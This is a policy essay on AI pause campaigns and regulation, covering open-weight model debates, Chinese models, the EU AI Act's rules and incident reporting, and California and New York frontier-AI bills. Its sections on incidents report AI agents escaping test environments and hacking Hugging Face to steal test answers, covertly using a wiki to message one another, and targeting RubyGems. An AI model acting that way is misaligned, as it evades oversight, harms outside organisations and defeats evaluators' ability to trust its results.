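The critic was right about Llama 2, which caused no catastrophe. But Elmore's warning about later releases now looks reasonable, at least for hacking. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites this finding without naming the developer, and American developers compete with Zhipu. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the open-weight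 model most capable of cyberattacks so far.

There is less evidence that open weights have caused serious harm in practice. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with an openly available hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, so the attacker might not have needed downloadable weights. Defenders use open models too. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

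Others thought Elmore had chosen the wrong company, since Meta's models lagged behind and its free models might take customers and income from OpenAI and Google, which were trying harder to build artificial general intelligence. Publishing weights could therefore slow the leading developers, an awkward possibility for a pause group. But it could also speed them up, since outside programmers find ways to train and run published models faster. Elmore was more concerned that Meta would keep publishing weights as its models improved. *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto* (Bender, 2026) reported that Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. There is no sign that the protest influenced the launch.

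Supporters of open models also argued that outsiders need access to a model to check it. Safety researchers can run experiments on published weights that a company might not allow on its own servers. A developer could invite researchers to study a model on its servers, but it would then decide who gets access and what they can test. Sending the weights only to selected researchers is not safe, because the weights can leak, as Llama's did after Meta shared them this way.

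Jeremy Howard had objected to licensing on the grounds that closed models concentrate power. That objection is more serious for a limit on weights than for a halt. A halt would stop OpenAI and Google from training more powerful models, whereas a limit on weights alone would let them carry on while removing their free competitors. A LessWrong commenter added that publishing a model looks generous to most people, so attacking Meta would make the more secretive companies look better. Elmore replied that the public favoured slowing down and regulating AI. Even if that is true, people who want regulation may not want a few companies to control the best models.

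Some critics proposed a temporary limit instead. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post, called a permanent ban naive, since the weights of GPT-5 would hardly be a catastrophic risk in 2100. It proposed letting developers publish a model after they had disclosed the threats it made possible and society had prepared for them. The plan assumed, for illustration, that the best open model would always be two years behind the best closed one, so people could see a closed model's effects before anyone published a similar one. The *Beyond the Binary* report (2026), which also proposes allowing release according to demonstrated safety, puts the gap at only a few months.

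### Chinese models and their American users

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights within ten days. After three days it had to stop taking new subscribers because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explained that Moonshot could reach many more users if other companies could run K3 on their own machines. A campaign to stop Moonshot from publishing weights would therefore have to overcome a strong business reason for doing so.

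The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind American ones in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example, the Zhipu model, came five months after Mythos Preview, so the delay is only slightly shorter. The change in what the models can do matters more, because the public used to get a slightly outdated chatbot for free after a few months, whereas now anyone may be able to download hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld.

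Keeping a model's weights closed does not fully protect its capabilities, because others can reproduce some of them by collecting the model's answers. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to do this with American models.

American businesses have also come to depend on Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models. These details come from the committees' report, as cited in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*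 (2026).

The two Republican chairmen behind the report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, accept much of Elmore's argument. They warn that copies are hard to trace and that users can remove the safeguards. But they want the United States to publish more weights. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall those models after release either.

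Most of the American industry is also against limits. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions, Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out, although both keep the weights of their leading models closed. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

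### China's draft controls

A limit in the United States alone would leave foreign developers and attackers free to use Chinese weights, so China's policy matters more than it did in 2023. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). According to Chan, the government could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Chan notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

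The ministry's stated reason was that AI should always remain under human control, which a pause group could also have said. But the draft would do little to stop publication. Xie and Huang (2026) reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that developers who want to release technology openly would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to foreigners who use Chinese models through websites and apps.

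Until the final rules take effect, exporters must register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad. They mainly have to give the sender, recipient, destination, purpose and price. This is trade information, and it would not show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

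The draft does give the Chinese government a point at which it could later refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets it as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow of models but is not doing so now. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials had discussed with several companies restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. President Xi Jinping called for both open source and security that month. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

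### Where the demand stands

Neither the United States nor the European Union has set a capability level above which developers may not publish weights. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting publication for now. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they still controlled.

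Lawmakers have been more willing to act against the theft of model weights. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU requires cybersecurity for the models it considers riskiest. Companies have their own reasons to accept such rules, since they spend heavily to train the models that could be stolen. The rules don't stop a company from releasing its weights by choice.

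PauseAI's requirement for approval before deployment would cover weights, though its proposal does not list them separately. ControlAI's application licences would be even harder to combine with open weights, because a developer cannot check who builds on anonymous downloads. The Future of Life Institute has proposed a five-year liability for released weights, which would make publication more expensive without forbidding it.

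Publishing weights is therefore a less prominent issue than when Elmore protested against it, but these groups still do not accept it. They mostly want the decision made earlier, with a regulator or a treaty determining whether a company may train or deploy the model at all. This also fits their international aims, since a rule against publication needs China's agreement to work. The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. If they ever used the dialogue to agree on a limit for weights, it would apply only to models not yet published.

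## 2023 to 2026: the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

When Elmore protested outside Meta in September 2023, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which now places binding duties on the developers of both open and closed frontier models. The Act is much weaker than a licensing law, because developers don't need permission to train a general-purpose model or offer it in Europe. They must, however, assess and reduce the dangers of their most powerful models and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

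### How general-purpose models came under the Act

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, sorted AI by its intended use. Software for screening job applicants faced strict rules, while a spam filter faced almost none. A model that can do both jobs has no single intended use, so the draft placed few obligations on its developer and most on the companies that built products with it. FLI was already lobbying before its 2023 open letter for the Act to cover general-purpose systems and to ban more kinds of manipulative AI.

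In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to the draft AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. FLI opposed the plan, and ControlAI, then a new organisation, campaigned against it. Negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they reached in December. Parliament's negotiators and many scientists had also wanted this result, so it is hard to say how much the two groups contributed.

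PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The protesters wanted a halt. There is little sign that PauseAI or its European chapters asked for specific amendments to the Act then, or later took up the details of its Code of Practice or the 2026 simplification law. PauseAI mainly wanted a treaty, while the negotiators in Brussels were deciding the conditions for selling AI in Europe.

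### What the Act requires above 10^25 FLOP

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. All developers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

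Stricter rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, for instance because of their measured capabilities or number of users. The European Commission (2024) estimated that training above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, so the stricter rules would not affect most universities and startups.

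PauseAI would forbid training above the same threshold, and ControlAI would require a licence. The Act only requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may arrive before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

The Commission can lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which could also be a reason to raise it once 10^25 FLOP becomes ordinary. Pause groups would want a lower threshold, and companies would probably ask for a higher one.

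The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, on a website that FLI maintains, sets out four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
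- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

These risks include the loss of human control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act therefore addresses the danger that most worries pause groups, although developers do most of the risk assessment themselves.

Free open-source models get a partial exemption. A table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that their developers don't have to provide technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data, and they must meet all four of the stricter duties if the model poses systemic risk. Developers outside Europe have the same duties if they offer a model there, so the law also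 applies to the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The money would go to the public budget. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

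| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can investigate developers and fine them |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

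### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to show they comply. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from about a thousand participants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's call for a six-month pause, was one of the experts who led the work. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk.

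Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its models against that standard and reports the results to the AI Office. It also promises to continue developing or offering a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest the European rules come to a condition for continuing to train. But the developer sets the standard and judges whether its own model meets it, much as Anthropic did under the voluntary policy that FLI wanted governments to replace in 2023. The AI Office can question the developer's judgment, but the developer doesn't need the Office's agreement to go ahead.

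Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta, which Elmore had targeted earlier, did not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and ask other companies more questions.

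The Code also gives campaigners a stronger basis for complaints than a voluntary pledge does. When PauseAI UK criticised Google DeepMind in 2025 for breaking its safety commitments, it could embarrass the company but could not ask a regulator to enforce them. If a signatory breaks the Code, the AI Office can treat this as evidence that the company has also failed in its duties under the Act. Outsiders will have trouble spotting such failures, though, because the full safety reports go to the Office and the public may see only summaries.

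### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year delay to the Act's rules on general-purpose models and on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. The Commission proposed a simplification law that November, and the EU adopted it in July 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the companies only part of what they wanted. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, on the stated grounds that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It left the duties for models with systemic risk in place, and the AI Office received its enforcement powers on schedule.

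The Omnibus also ended the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal act and make it valid throughout the EU. The Commission still assesses whether the Code is adequate, but a developer that follows it fully gets no legal presumption of compliance and could still be challenged over whether its safeguards are good enough.

A further change gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. When it investigates these products, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. Inspectors enforcing a halt would need similar powers, but the Office's are for supervising products and cover only premises in the EU, so officials could not use them to enter an American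 data centre where OpenAI was training its next model.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

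In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Incidents disclosed in July had given reason for such questions. OpenAI said two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

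OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or taken any model off the market. This does not necessarily show weakness, since, as Christoph points out, the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

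The Office may not have enough experts for a harder case. Before enforcement began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. By the end of July, the EU was expanding the Office, Fortune (2026) reported, but it is recruiting from a small pool of people who know how to evaluate frontier models.

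### When must a developer report an incident?

Reports of serious incidents could help pause groups make their case, since politicians may find an actual escape by an AI model more convincing than a forecast of one. The Act requires these reports, but three incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 show that it leaves a lot up to the developer.

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

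In the spring, OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after researchers found the posts. Accounts differ on whether it filed a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says it did and that the Commission would not give the date, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported the incident.

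The third incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, but that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

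OpenAI may not have had to report any of the three. Hennis (2026) raises this doubt about the company's own filing in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a new model escapes while its developer is still testing it, lawyers can argue that the Act does not yet apply.

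There are two replies to this argument. First, OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If Sol was already on sale, the exception for models not yet on the market would not cover it, even though the incident happened during a test. Second, Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. But neither reply clearly covers a model that a company builds and uses only internally. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that rules applied at the point of sale could miss such models.

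Another difficulty is deciding what makes an incident serious. The Act's definition depends on the outcome, and covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face break-in might count as serious harm to property. The thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki are harder to fit into any of the four categories. If the agents never got into RubyGems, that incident probably doesn't fit either. Yet a regulator worried about losing control would want to know about agents that secretly use somebody else's website to communicate, whether or not they broke anything. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

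The Commission has not yet filled this gap. Its draft guidance of September 2025 explains serious incidents involving high-risk uses of AI but expressly leaves out the duty in Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). In November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting incidents under that article. The form lists what a company should include, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason not to report, but the company still has to decide whether an incident is serious enough.

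The Code sets more precise deadlines. Signatories promise a first report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to another computer. OpenAI signed the Code, so the AI Office can ask when the company knew about each incident and why it waited. But the Office can only ask about incidents it has heard of, and outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems incidents months after they began.

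American states have since passed their own reporting laws, and a clear European definition would help them too. Asking the Commission to include escapes from test environments and other near misses in that definition would be a modest but valuable request for a pause group. Including them would give the public and lawmakers a better record of how often developers lose control of their models, though it would not slow development by itself.

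### Could the Commission stop a training run?

On 11 September 2026, after the disclosures about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These are the Act's strongest powers over a model, and they all concern the European market.

The AI Office would normally begin by asking for documents. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's interface and, if necessary, the source code. The Commission could then request changes under Article 93 and fine a developer that refused.

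Article 93 is oddly worded. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the more general duties, but it doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. It can have a model withdrawn without meeting that condition, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before letting the Commission take a leading product off the market. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without using Article 93.

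Withdrawing a model from sale would not stop its developer from using it internally or training a successor, and a recall could not retrieve weights the developer had already published. The developer would lose its European customers and some of the money for its next training run, but it could go on selling elsewhere. Companies have given up the European market for a model before. In 2024 Meta declined to release in the EU a new version of Llama that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

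The Act also lacks most of what MIRI's researchers call an "Off Switch". It does not require anyone to register AI chips, and no official can order a data centre to shut down. It does provide a list of the largest models on the European market and staff with the legal right to examine them. An international regulator would need both, as well as access to models that companies never release.

One provision could in theory be used to pause training. While the Commission is discussing a model with its developer, the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. A company could offer to suspend training until it had fixed its test environments, and would then risk a fine if it resumed early. However, the Commission cannot impose such a commitment unless the developer proposes it.

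## 2024 to 2026: frontier-AI bills in California, New York and other states

California's lawmakers have more direct power over AI companies than the European Commission does, since most of the leading developers are based there. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted weaker laws that mainly require developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

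### What SB 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that were trained further with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year. It could have adjusted the dollar thresholds only for inflation, so a developer that learned to train a dangerous model for $50 million would have had no duties under the bill.

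The bill was meant to prevent *critical harm*, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This last category covers part of what pause groups mean by losing control of AI.

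Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and the protocol had to describe when it would do so. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but if a developer broke the law, the state attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. The company would already have been able to comply if the court ordered a shutdown.

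After training a model, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model and could use it internally only to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law. For example, the company could not let the model write code for its successor. The EU AI Act has no equally clear rule for models that a company does not release.

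The developer would have judged the risk itself, subject to several checks. An independent auditor would have examined its compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it could not have punished employees who warned the state about dangers.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, rather than making them strictly liable. A court would have considered the quality of a company's protocol, whether the company had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that ordinary American injury law already required reasonable care from AI developers, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty.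 It also would have let the attorney general enforce that duty, including by seeking fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a later violation. The fines would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The bill also required data-centre operators to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines. This applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days. These requirements may have been the most useful part of the bill for groups that want governments to be able to stop a training run, but none of the later state laws described here copied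 them.

### What the amendments removed

Earlier versions were stricter. In April 2024, the bill also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if they could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. This would have kept the law up to date as algorithms improved. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee complained that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks, and lawmakers eventually replaced the rule with the $100 million condition. In an April 2024 analysis, the committee quoted FLI's pause letter at length to explain why regulation was urgent, including the passage that asks governments to impose a moratorium if companies won't pause, though the bill contained no moratorium.

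The next version limited training as well as release. It barred developers from starting to train a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This rule was the closest SB 1047 came to a pause, but it would have been hard to enforce because nobody can test a model before it is trained. Amendments shown in a mid-2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted it.

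Lawmakers also softened the standard for a developer's protocol. It now only had to explain how the company would take reasonable care to avoid producing an unreasonably dangerous model, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce one. Lawmakers dropped the penalties for perjury and replaced a planned state division for frontier models with a nine-member board that would approve changes to the thresholds.

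Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted several of its suggested changes, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained critical, and all three had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

### PauseAI US and the other supporters

PauseAI US supported SB 1047 even though the bill would not have paused AI development. On 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote, the podcast Doom Debates released *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate*, in which Holly Elmore defended the bill against Greg Tanaka, a member of the Palo Alto city council. The episode notes list PauseAI among the bill's key supporters, along with Anthropic and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

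Elmore cited two surveys of Californian voters. The Center for AI Safety's survey found 77 per cent in favour of the bill, and FLI's found 59 per cent. Both organisations wanted the bill to pass, and the Center's political arm was one of the bill's three official sponsors. A third poll is better evidence, because supporters and opponents agreed on the wording. It found 62 per cent in favour and 25 per cent opposed, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters. Elmore was therefore right that most voters favoured the bill, though the margin depended on how pollsters described it.

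FLI registered its support with the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024. PauseAI US was not on that committee's list, and the later Assembly committee list included no pause group, not even FLI. The lists include only groups that had formally submitted a position by a certain date, so a group's absence is weak evidence that it was neutral. FLI still supported the bill in September, when it condemned the veto.

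MIRI, ControlAI and Stop AI seem to have taken no public position on SB 1047, and neither committee listed any of them as an opponent. No pause group appears to have publicly rejected the bill as too weak.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who were among SB 1047's strongest supporters, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* of 7 August 2024. They pointed out that the bill had no licensing system, did not require companies to get the government's permission to train or deploy a model, and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. The letter was meant to reassure Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders, but a pause group could have used the same description as a list of what to demand next, since PauseAI and ControlAI wanted developers to be required to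 get permission.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, had supported it.

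In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable objection to any compute threshold, but it is hard to accept as the main reason for the veto. Companies had asked for a high threshold so that startups would be exempt, and a year later Newsom signed a law that applied its main duties to even fewer developers.

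Astral Codex Ten attributes the veto to wealthy technology investors, especially Ron Conway, who donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. The donation and Conway's opposition to the bill fit this explanation but do not prove it. Newsom also had public reasons to worry about the industry, because it is so important to California's economy.

Aguirre (2024), writing for FLI in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, called the veto "incredibly disappointing." He said the bill would have held the largest companies to safety testing they had already promised to do. In its 2023 safety standards, FLI had asked for much more, including government approval before training.

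### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

After vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose another approach. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", according to Senator Wiener's office. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to put the recommendations into practice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how they identify dangerous capabilities, when they use outside testers, how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage risks from models that they use internally. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.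 Smaller companies that train frontier models need to publish only basic information, such as a model's intended uses.

The law does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could write in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation is not a pause group, but its complaint resembles one FLI made about voluntary commitments in 2023.

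Wiener left the shutdown capability, the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk and the checks on data centre customers out of SB 53. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) shows that amendments made shortly before the vote removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 53 still protects whistleblowers, although contractors lost that protection.

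SB 53's revenue threshold makes Newsom's objection to SB 1047 look weaker. Business groups complained that SB 53 left out small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An earlier warning from the governor's own experts against thresholds based on a company's size supported their complaint.

Anthropic supported the bill and told the committee that it would formalise practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. This suggests that SB 53 changed little at first. Anthropic's main argument was that competition might later tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Companies can still lower their standards openly under the law, but it is harder to do so quietly because they can be fined for breaking their frameworks and must explain why they change them.

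SB 53 covers models that a company never releases. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, note that the law does not specify how officials should analyse them.

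The committee listed FLI as a supporter and listed no other pause group on either side. Speaking for FLI, Kleinman (2025) praised the law in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* and called its signing "a landmark moment", but said that more work remained. There seems to be no public record of a position from PauseAI US, ControlAI, MIRI or Stop AI.

### New York's two versions of RAISE

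New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, before SB 53 had reached Newsom. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, which was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. Under the bill, a company could not release a model if its own tests showed that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company's safety plan also had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce that risk, so a plan without any protections would have broken the law.

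The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, regardless of revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* says this would probably have included Safe Superintelligence, which trains large models but sells nothing. Under SB 53, a company with no revenue has only the lighter duties. The difference matters to pause groups because a company that aims directly at superintelligence may not have a product until it succeeds.

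Transformer also found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York that year. The group had spent a further $100,000-plus on digital advertising against RAISE and other state bills. In one poll, 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the legislation.

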